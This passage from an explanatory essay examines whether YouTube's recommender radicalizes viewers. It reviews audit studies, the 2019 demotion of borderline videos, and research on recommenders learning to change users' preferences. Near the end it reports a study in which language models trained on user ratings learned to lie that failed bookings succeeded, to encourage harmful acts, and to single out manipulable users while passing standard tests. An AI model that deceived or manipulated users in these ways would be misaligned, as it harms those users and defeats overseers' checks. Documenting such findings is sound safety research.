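A change in viewing is only indirect evidence of radicalization. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues adopt a definition of radicalization as a change in beliefs, feelings and behavior that increasingly justifies violence between groups, but they use comments on alt-right videos as a proxy for it. This proxy can include people who comment approvingly but move no closer to violence, and it can miss people who come to accept a video's argument without commenting.

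Chen, Nyhan and colleagues used survey answers from 2018 to predict what participants watched about two years later. Hostility toward women strongly predicted how much alternative and extremist video they watched. For an otherwise typical person, the model predicts 0.4 minutes a week of alternative videos at the lowest level of hostility and 383 minutes at the highest. For extremist videos, it predicts 0.08 and 51 minutes. Racial resentment also predicted more viewing, but not after the researchers accounted for hostility toward women.

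These attitudes existed before the recorded viewing, so that viewing can't have created them, though videos people watched before 2018 could have. Answers to the same questions in 2018 and 2020 were highly correlated, at 0.92 for racial resentment and 0.79 for hostility toward women, so most people's views stayed much the same relative to other people's. A few heavy viewers could still have changed a great deal without noticeably lowering the overall correlation.

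An experiment can test the effect on beliefs more directly by randomly assigning recommendations. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and showed real YouTube videos. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they gave some participants balanced recommendations and others slanted ones, then asked for their opinions on policy. Even heavily slanted recommendations had only limited effects on those opinions.

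This is the strongest evidence against the idea that slanted recommendations quickly change ordinary people's views, but it doesn't rule out slower change. Cain watched the same creators for years, and the beliefs he formed about race and immigration went well beyond an opinion on one policy. Researchers can't ethically spend two years steering volunteers toward white nationalism, so an experiment matching his experience is unlikely.

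### The 2019 demotion of borderline videos

Most of these studies examined YouTube after it had changed the system its critics were describing. In *Continuing our work to improve recommendations on YouTube* (January 2019), YouTube announced that it would reduce recommendations of "borderline" videos and videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were miracle cures for serious illnesses, claims that the earth is flat and blatantly false accounts of the September 11 attacks. The change would affect less than 1% of videos and begin with a very small set in the United States. The videos would stay on the site and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to the channel's subscribers.

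The system begins with the judgments of outside raters, who train with the same public guidelines that Google uses for search results, according to YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations*. These raters are separate from the staff who decide whether a video breaks YouTube's rules. YouGov reports that each video gets about nine opinions and that critical subjects also need approval from certified experts, such as doctors for medical videos.

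Goodrow explained on YouTube's blog in 2021 that raters judge whether a video is inaccurate, misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful. YouTube combines their answers into a score and trains a classifier to reproduce the raters' judgments across the site. It lowers any video the classifier labels borderline in recommendations, even for viewers who would rate it highly. A separate assessment of "authoritativeness" is based on the speaker's expertise and reputation and on whether the video delivers what it promises. On news and information topics, YouTube promotes videos with higher authoritativeness scores.

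#### The 70% figure

In December 2019, YouTube announced that watch time on borderline videos had fallen by 70% in the United States. The figure covers only viewing that began with a recommendation for a channel the viewer did not subscribe to. Firstpost's *YouTube announces 70 percent decline in watch time of 'borderline content'* (2019) describes this as a decline among non-subscribers. An information sheet from YouTube omits the word "borderline" from the result, so a reader could take it for a 70% fall in all viewing from such recommendations.

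Suppose Americans watched 100 hours of borderline videos before the change, 30 through recommendations for unfamiliar channels and 70 through subscriptions, searches and links. A 70% cut in viewing from those recommendations would remove 21 hours, only 21% of the total. The drop would be smaller if some people went looking for the missing videos. YouTube has not published the actual proportions.

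Outsiders also can't check the 70% figure, because they don't know which videos the company counted. If YouTube used its own classifier to identify borderline videos, it would have neither demoted nor counted any that the classifier missed. YouTube's category also differs from the ones researchers use. It includes flat-earth videos and false cancer cures, which are not necessarily political, and it may exclude a white nationalist's videos on other subjects. A 70% fall in borderline viewing therefore doesn't mean that far-right viewing fell by the same amount.

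In 2021 Goodrow wrote that recommended borderline videos accounted for "significantly below 1%" of viewing, and that YouTube's goal was to keep them below 0.5% of all views. If their share of viewing time matched their share of views, 0.5% of a billion hours a day would still be 5 million hours.

By March 2021, YouTube had extended the demotion to every country where it operated, according to the information sheet. YouTube did not publish equivalent percentages for those countries. Ballard (2023), in *Perhaps YouTube Fixed Its Algorithm. It Did Not Fix its Extremism Problem*, argues that dangerous videos still spread in communities that don't speak English, through recommendations and through links on other services. Most of the large audits examined American viewers or English-language channels, so they can't show whether this is true.

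#### What the audits can say about the earlier system

The dates of the studies limit what they can show about the years when Cain moved to the right:

| Study | Period of the data | Records recommendations? | Includes viewing history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, browsing panel | January 2016 to December 2019 | No | Yes, from real viewing |
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, comments | Up to 2018 | No | Partly, through earlier comments |
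| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, recommendations | May to July 2019 | Yes | No |
| Ledwich and Zaitsev | 2019 | Yes | No |
| Chen, Nyhan and colleagues | July to December 2020 | Yes | Yes |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, bots | Early 2023, with histories from 2021 and 2022 | Yes | Yes |

No study in the table recorded the personalized recommendations that YouTube made before 2019. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that testing the old system would require recreating YouTube as it was, which they believe is impossible. They limit the conclusions they draw from their bots to the period since 2019.

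The browsing panel is the best substitute because three of its four years came before the demotion. It showed no growth in the far-right audience and no drift toward the far right within sessions. This counts against the strongest version of Tufekci's thesis, that YouTube was pushing large numbers of ordinary viewers toward extremes. It is weaker evidence about Cain, because these averages would not show one person's path through thousands of recommendations.

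The panel also covers the months in 2017 or 2018 when the REINFORCE system probably launched. It shows no surge in far-right viewers, which makes a large effect from the system less likely, but a small one could have occurred without changing the overall trend. YouTube made hundreds of other changes in those years, so nobody could attribute a change in the panel's viewing to one candidate generator.

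### Shorts and elections

Recent audits have turned to Shorts, where viewers swipe from one video to the next and choose much less of what they watch. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) followed chains of recommendations from videos about two political subjects, the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's election. Entertainment dominated the South China Sea chain from the first recommendation, and made up the majority of the Taiwan chain after the first recommendation. In chains that started from general videos, the share of political material fell from about 10% to almost nothing.

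Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, detect this kind of drift from the videos' images. They extract the most noticeable frames from each video, caption them, and turn the frames and captions into lists of numbers that can be compared along a chain of recommendations. They also found that topics shifted, with notable differences between political and general subjects.

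This is nearly the opposite of a political rabbit hole. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* suggests that YouTube may be systematically avoiding politics. A simpler explanation may be that most people use Shorts for entertainment, and a recommender with little data on a viewer will tend to offer what most people watch. We can't infer much from either explanation about what YouTube recommends to someone who has already watched hundreds of political Shorts.

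*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), which traced recommendations over five steps during the 2022 French presidential campaign, reports a different result for longer political videos. Videos by far-left public figures appeared 444,116 times and videos by far-right figures 150,927 times. The study attributes their prominence to a system built for engagement, but establishing this would require data on how many videos each side had published and how popular they were. If far-left figures had three times as many popular videos, a recommender with no political leaning could produce the same ratio.

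The French results also show that recommendations closely matched the politics of the videos an account had watched. This was true of both left-wing and centrist videos, and the estimated effect was larger for centrist ones. The American studies also found that YouTube mostly gave people more of what they were already watching.

### Small averages and rare cases

Extremist viewing is so concentrated among a few people that an average is not very informative. In Chen, Nyhan and colleagues' sample of 1,181, 0.6% of participants, or about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Among everyone who watched at least one extremist video, the median time was 0.6 minutes a week, though a handful watched for hours.

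Rare events can still involve many people on a service as large as YouTube. Hosseinmardi and colleagues put its active American audience at over 250 million. If 1% of them followed a recommendation to an unfamiliar extremist channel in five months, as in Chen, Nyhan and colleagues' sample, that would be 2.5 million people. Nobody has measured how many such viewers adopt the channel's beliefs, but if one in a thousand did, there would be 2,500 new extremists. At the same rates, a sample of 1,181 people would include about 0.01 converts on average, so a study of that size would probably find none.

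The small average effects are therefore compatible with Cain's account. The studies give good reason to reject the claim that YouTube's recommendations have typically radicalized its viewers since 2019. They can't rule out that recommendations contributed to radicalizing a small number of people, which could matter a great deal if some of them turned to violence.

The studies are also short compared with the experience they are meant to test. Each history in the main bot experiment contained 120 videos, while Cain's log had more than 12,000. To save time, the researchers had the bots compress months of viewing into two or three days, and they acknowledge that the recommender might have responded differently to the same videos at a normal pace.

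Most of the data come from desktop browsers, although Hosseinmardi and colleagues found in a separate panel that the share of users visiting YouTube each month was about twice as large on mobile as on desktop. People also watch on television sets, where browser extensions can't record anything. YouTube may also use people's activity on other websites. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking* (2026) examines this possibility for political recommendations and misinformation. An automated account that only watches YouTube videos would lack that browsing history.

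Audits also treat the supply of videos as fixed. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) treats extremism as a process in which platforms' incentives affect both what people watch and what creators make. If the recommender rewards a creator for becoming more extreme, an audit that compares recommendations with subscriptions would count subscribers' views of the more extreme videos as their own choice.

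YouTube has data that could settle some of these questions. In its A/B tests of the REINFORCE system, it could have used the researchers' channel labels to compare far-right viewing in the two groups, with a sample thousands of times larger than any outsider's.

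## Does long-term reward favor changing what users want?

Audits show what YouTube recommends and what people watch, while another line of research starts from the training objective. If a recommender earns reward for what a viewer does in the hours or days after a recommendation, it may earn more by changing what the viewer wants. This could happen on any subject, from politics to cooking, without any engineer intending it.

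The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a well-known version of this argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A skeptical blog post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), quotes his central claim that an algorithm can get more clicks if it learns to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". For example, if a viewer is equally likely to want tennis or jazz on any visit, a single recommendation will be right half the time. If the viewer comes to want tennis on nine visits out of ten, recommending tennis will be right 90% of the time. Russell added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on.

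### From reward to influence

The argument has four premises:

1. The reward depends on what the viewer wants.
2. Recommendations change what the viewer wants.
3. With a long horizon, a recommendation gets credit for later viewing, including any viewing that the change brings about.
4. Training favors recommendations with higher returns, so it favors those that change viewers profitably.

Suppose a familiar video brings 10 minutes of viewing now and 10 minutes later in the evening. An unfamiliar one brings 8 minutes now, but it gives the viewer a new interest that brings 14 minutes later. A myopic recommender picks the familiar video, while one that counts later viewing in full picks the unfamiliar one, because it brings 22 minutes in total instead of 20. With a discount factor γ, the returns are 10 + 10γ and 8 + 14γ, so the unfamiliar video has the higher return whenever γ is above 0.5.

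When a recommender is trained on minutes watched, a 22-minute viewing earns the same reward whether the viewer has discovered jazz and will enjoy it for years or has started watching gambling videos and will come to regret it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a more extreme example. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one a recommender shows him scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores +100. If the recommender keeps showing him conspiracy theories, the total reward is positive once the horizon reaches three steps. The researchers also analyze a simplified case with two sets of preferences, where a user who moves to the second can't return to the first. They prove that if the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, causing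 the change always yields more total reward over a long enough horizon.

### Whether training finds the incentive

An incentive can exist without affecting what a recommender does. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive "present" if changing users would improve the score, "revealed" if the learning algorithm would discover this with enough data and capacity, and "pursued" if the trained system acts on it. Russell's version moves quickly from "present" to "pursued". He was describing algorithms that maximize clicks, but an algorithm that learns only from the next click is not rewarded for making a viewer more predictable next month.

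Krueger and colleagues also point out that a recommender can shift its audience's average tastes without changing any one person's. For example, a news service full of inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away, and the remaining readers may be easier to predict.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use a causal diagram to examine the incentive. In one path, a recommendation affects the viewer's interests, which then affect the viewer's later behavior and the reward. They call user tampering "learnable" if a recommender can gain reward through this path. A trained recommender "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect interests. Researchers can simulate such a world, but YouTube could not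 run this test on real viewers.

This can happen without the recommender having an explicit model of a viewer's interests. In an example from the paper, Alice and Bob click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The recommender's records of them are identical, though an article on national politics would probably appeal more to Alice. If some sequence of articles leads to more clicks later in the training data, the recommender can learn to use that sequence without representing why it works.

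Kasirzadeh and Evans then simulated a recommender that made 30 political recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They assumed that seeing material from the opposing side made users more attached to their own. A Q-learning recommender learned to test a left-wing user's tastes, then show mostly right-wing material, and switch to left-wing material for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom it could not polarize, it recommended what they already liked.

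A rough calculation shows why this could increase total clicks. A "strong left" user in the simulation starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. If seeing six right-wing articles raised the user's click rate on left-wing articles to 60%, the user would click on about 15 of 30 recommendations when the other 24 were left-wing, compared with 12 if all 30 were left-wing. The strategy produces more clicks only after 15 recommendations, so a recommender with a shorter horizon would have no reason to use it.

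The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find and use such an opportunity, but the simulation's designers built the opportunity in. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. The algorithm's polarizing strategy therefore had only a small advantage, although the alternative would also have polarized users a little, since about three of its ten random articles would have come from the opposing side.

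### What YouTube's equations reward

Both reinforcement-learning systems that Google described in 2019 count later engagement. Chen and colleagues weight each clicked video by its return, so a click on the unfamiliar video in the first example would count 10% more than a click on the familiar one. In SlateQ, Ie and colleagues estimate a long-term value that includes the discounted value of the viewer's state after the video. If people who like both tennis and jazz watch more than people who like only tennis, a video that gives a tennis fan a taste for jazz gets a higher score. In the SlateQ simulations, moving viewers' interests toward better topics was one way to raise engagement.

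Both systems count later engagement, but it is less clear how much their recommendations change what people want. The dispute over Minmin Chen's "different state" remark showed that the system's summary of a viewer can change while the viewer's tastes stay the same. In the 2025 experiments on a copy of YouTube, even heavily slanted recommendations had only limited effects on people's policy opinions. Tastes in entertainment may be easier to change, but neither of the 2019 papers measured them.

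Several features of the published systems also weaken the incentive. The REINFORCE return covers 4 to 10 hours, so developing a user's interest over a month adds nothing to the return unless it also raises viewing on the same day. A recommender could still greatly change what someone wants over a year if every small step increased viewing within hours. But the return would not favor reducing viewing this week to increase it next month. SlateQ could account for viewing further into the future, though the number of days is undisclosed.

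An unfamiliar video must also attract enough clicks. If 5% of viewers click on the familiar video and 4% on the unfamiliar one, the familiar video has the higher expected return even with the long horizon, at 1.0 minutes per showing compared with 0.88.

The returns also depend on what the older recommenders did next, since neither system corrects for their later choices. Suppose the unfamiliar video leads to 14 later minutes if the recommender follows up on the new interest, and 10 otherwise. If the old recommenders followed up half the time, the later minutes average 12, so the average return in the log is 8 + 12, or 20 minutes, the same as for the familiar video. Both systems can learn to start a change that the existing recommenders already tend to complete, but they are poor at discovering a new multi-step plan, except gradually through repeated retraining.

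The REINFORCE system was one of many candidate generators, so it could not ensure that the right follow-up video appeared. However, its return could include viewing that other recommenders had prompted, so it could receive credit for results it did not fully control.

The ranking method YouTube was using by 2024 still counted later rewards, while the language model that generated candidates by 2025 learned to predict the next click.

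Google's own researchers created the clearest incentives to change what people watch by adding rewards for new topics and more varied viewing. They did this openly because they expected viewers to benefit, so neither reward depended on an algorithm discovering an unintended strategy.

### The skeptics' case

*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* argues that current systems probably haven't learned to change preferences, although a sufficiently sophisticated one would. Making people more predictable is hard, and the benefit could be lost in random variation or be tiny compared with that of showing people what they already like. The post also distinguishes changing preferences from providing information. Someone who discovers a new channel may watch many more of its videos because they have always liked that kind of thing.

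Noise is a strong objection for a single video but a weaker one for a service as large as YouTube. Suppose the return varies between visits with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, and the unfamiliar video's true advantage is 2 minutes. About 7,200 clicks on each video would make that difference twice its standard error. Popular videos get far more clicks than that, and a neural network can also combine evidence from similar videos. But most videos get far fewer clicks, and the system would also have to separate the video's effect from differences between the people who chose it.

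The distinction between information and preference is harder to apply. A person who discovers jazz may find out that it exists, learn to hear what is good about it, and come to want more of it. The log records only that the person watches more jazz, so it can't establish that a recommender changed anyone's preferences.

Extreme videos may get more clicks right away, in which case even a recommender that ignores long-term effects would promote them. So promoting them doesn't show that a recommender has learned to make people extreme.

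### Why a myopic recommender can still change people

Carroll and colleagues show that rewarding a recommender only for the user's next response would remove only part of the problem of long horizons encouraging it to change what users want. A shorter horizon rules out plans that take many steps and removes the reward for influencing a viewer slowly. But it also ignores the long-term harms of influence. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today but makes people trust the recommendations less later, and a system has a reason to avoid it only if its reward includes that later effect. The researchers note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

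A myopic recommender can also change what people want through ordinary retraining, even though its training doesn't reward it for causing the change. Suppose a viewer clicks on 12% of tennis videos and 10% of jazz videos, and a week of seeing one subject raises its click rate by a percentage point. The recommender shows tennis because it has the higher rate. A week later the rate is 13%, so the new data support the same choice, and after ten weeks it is 22%.

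Selection between versions of a recommender can add an incentive to change what users want. Krueger and colleagues tested the effect of selection with a simple game in which defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point at the next step. A learner rewarded only for the present should defect every time, and a basic REINFORCE learner with γ at 0 did so. The researchers then trained groups of learners together and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large groups, the learners often cooperated. Each one still learned only from immediate rewards, but selection favored those whose earlier choices had left them better off.

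Even without selection, a Q-learning program with γ set to 0 kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Its current choice usually matched its previous one, so it credited its current cooperation with rewards that its previous cooperation had earned.

YouTube's A/B tests could have a similar effect, because engineers keep the version that does better. A version that makes its viewers easier to please has an advantage in the test even if its model predicts only the next click, and engineers could keep it without knowing why it did better.

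Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that people become more interested in whatever topic they see, so some change in interests was inevitable. With selection between versions, predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The researchers tried moving the learners between groups of users so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

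### Measuring a preference shift

To find out whether a recommender has changed what people want, researchers need to know what those people would have wanted without it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose to estimate this before a new system goes live. They train a model on logs of what people saw and chose, and use it to predict how preferences would develop under different recommenders. They then measure the shift as

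$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the person chose, $u_t$ represents their preferences under the recommender, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ represents the preferences they would have had under some trusted baseline. Each product measures how well the item suits one set of preferences. *D* is large when people engage with things that would not have appealed to them under the baseline.

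The researchers tried two baselines, the person's starting preferences and the preferences they would develop if recommendations were random. They tested the method only on simulated users. Users with certain preferences made more predictable choices, which gave the recommender a reason to move people toward those preferences. This table gives the total engagement as judged by each set of preferences:

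| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but its recommendations had a value slightly below zero when judged by the users' starting preferences. The measured shift from those preferences was 7.57 (7.49 plus 0.08), compared with 3.72 for the myopic recommender. In this simulation, looking further ahead led to larger shifts.

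The penalty trained the recommender to score well by all three standards. It eliminated most of the shift but reduced engagement under reinforcement learning by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but YouTube's engineers have launched changes for gains of under 1%. The loss might be very different with real viewers.

These results relied on direct access to the simulated users' preferences, which no company has for real people. When the researchers used their learned model to evaluate the unpenalized system, they estimated a shift of 4.30 from the starting preferences instead of 7.57, missing more than two-fifths of it. The model still ranked that system below the penalized one. A recommender trained entirely on choices simulated by the learned model did almost as well on the combined score as one trained on the simulated users themselves (15.52 compared with 16.05).

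Applying the method to YouTube would be much harder. The researchers assumed they knew how people with given preferences choose between items. They could check predicted choices against real ones, but nobody can observe a real viewer's preferences directly. The random baseline is also impractical, since Chen and colleagues ruled out showing viewers random videos.

A live test could avoid some of these problems. YouTube could give one group a long-horizon recommender and another a myopic one, then switch both to the same system and see whether their choices still differed months later. The SlateQ test came close to the first half of this design, but Ie and colleagues reported no results from after it ended. Even a lasting difference would not show whether people's desires had changed or only their knowledge of what was available.

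### Removing the incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the incentive to change users' preferences without penalizing change itself. Their method ignores any reward a recommendation gains by altering the viewer's preferences. It calculates later rewards using the preferences the viewer would have had after a default recommendation.

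In the first example, the unfamiliar video would no longer get credit for creating a new interest. If the viewer would have watched 10 minutes of video later without that interest, the unfamiliar video's return falls from 22 minutes to 18, below the familiar video's 20. The recommender can still respond if a friend introduces the viewer to jazz, but it gets no reward for creating that interest itself.

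Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the simulated news service from Krueger and colleagues. They let the recommender build loyalty by serving people well but did not reward it for changing their interests. Users' interests then changed more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, even with a random recommender, because the simulated users always became more interested in what they saw.

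The method therefore makes a recommender safe only if unintended changes are mostly harmless. The researchers describe a case where these changes would be harmful. If the content that most interests people also radicalizes them, a recommender that only tries to interest them will radicalize them without aiming to.

There is also a practical obstacle, because engineers can't tell from experiments alone how much of a reward comes through changed preferences beyond a single step. They would need further assumptions or a good simulation of the viewer, and Chen and colleagues had judged such a simulation unworkable for YouTube.

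Kasirzadeh and Evans warn against the simpler remedy of learning a person's preferences once and rewarding the recommender according to that fixed record. Someone who later became interested in politics on their own would keep getting recommendations based on their old tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest combining several models instead, using reinforcement learning for the interests of creators and society but not for the part that represents the viewer.

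### Training on people's approval

Replacing watch time with approval may not solve the problem. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn positive ratings from simulated users. The models learned to tell users that failed flight bookings had succeeded, since the users could not see the error. In therapy-like conversations, they learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful.

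The harm could also be limited to a few users. In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users would reward such encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from clues in their descriptions and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. An average across all YouTube viewers could likewise miss a shift confined to a few.

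The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the trained model began to talk users out of booking at all.

These models learned to manipulate with horizons of only one or two steps. Horizons of up to ten steps did not significantly increase the harm, though the researchers attributed this to unstable training and expect longer horizons to become more dangerous with better methods. The results show that a short horizon does not prevent manipulation when the feedback is easy to game. They are weaker evidence about YouTube, because a chatbot can write what a particular person wants to hear, while a recommender can only choose among existing videos. The experiments also measured only harmful answers, not lasting changes in what users wanted.

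### Which changes are harmful?

People's tastes change all the time, and helping someone discover an interest is one of the things a recommender is for. To penalize only harmful changes, engineers must decide whose judgment counts when a person's earlier and later selves disagree. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers and found a serious weakness in each:

| What the system tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
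|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Their final preferences | Ignores any objections they had at the start |
| Their starting preferences | Can hold them to views they would have outgrown |
| The preferences they would have developed without the system | Gives no credit for helping them improve on that course |
| Their preferences at each moment, provided the system does not alter how those develop | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
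| Their immediate response only | Still allows clickbait and makes the system less useful |
| One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Designers must decide what people ought to want |
| Every set of preferences they might have, each of which must favor the system over doing nothing | May permit only doing nothing |

The researchers place reinforcement learning recommenders in the first row because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. Satisfaction surveys have the same problem because the recommendations may have changed the person answering them.

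Users' original preferences are not a safe standard either. In another of the paper's examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that follows his original preferences will encourage him to become one, even though he will hate being one.

Several of the answers also require a definition of "doing nothing". On YouTube, that might mean a blank homepage, a list of the most popular videos, or new videos from the viewer's subscriptions. Each would influence people differently, so whether a recommender looks harmful could depend on which baseline it is compared with.

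The mathematics can't determine which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues show this by keeping all the numbers in Bob's example but changing the story so that the influence seems desirable. YouTube already makes some of these judgments when it demotes borderline videos. That policy is based on the content of each video, though, and does not measure how a long series of acceptable videos changes the viewer.
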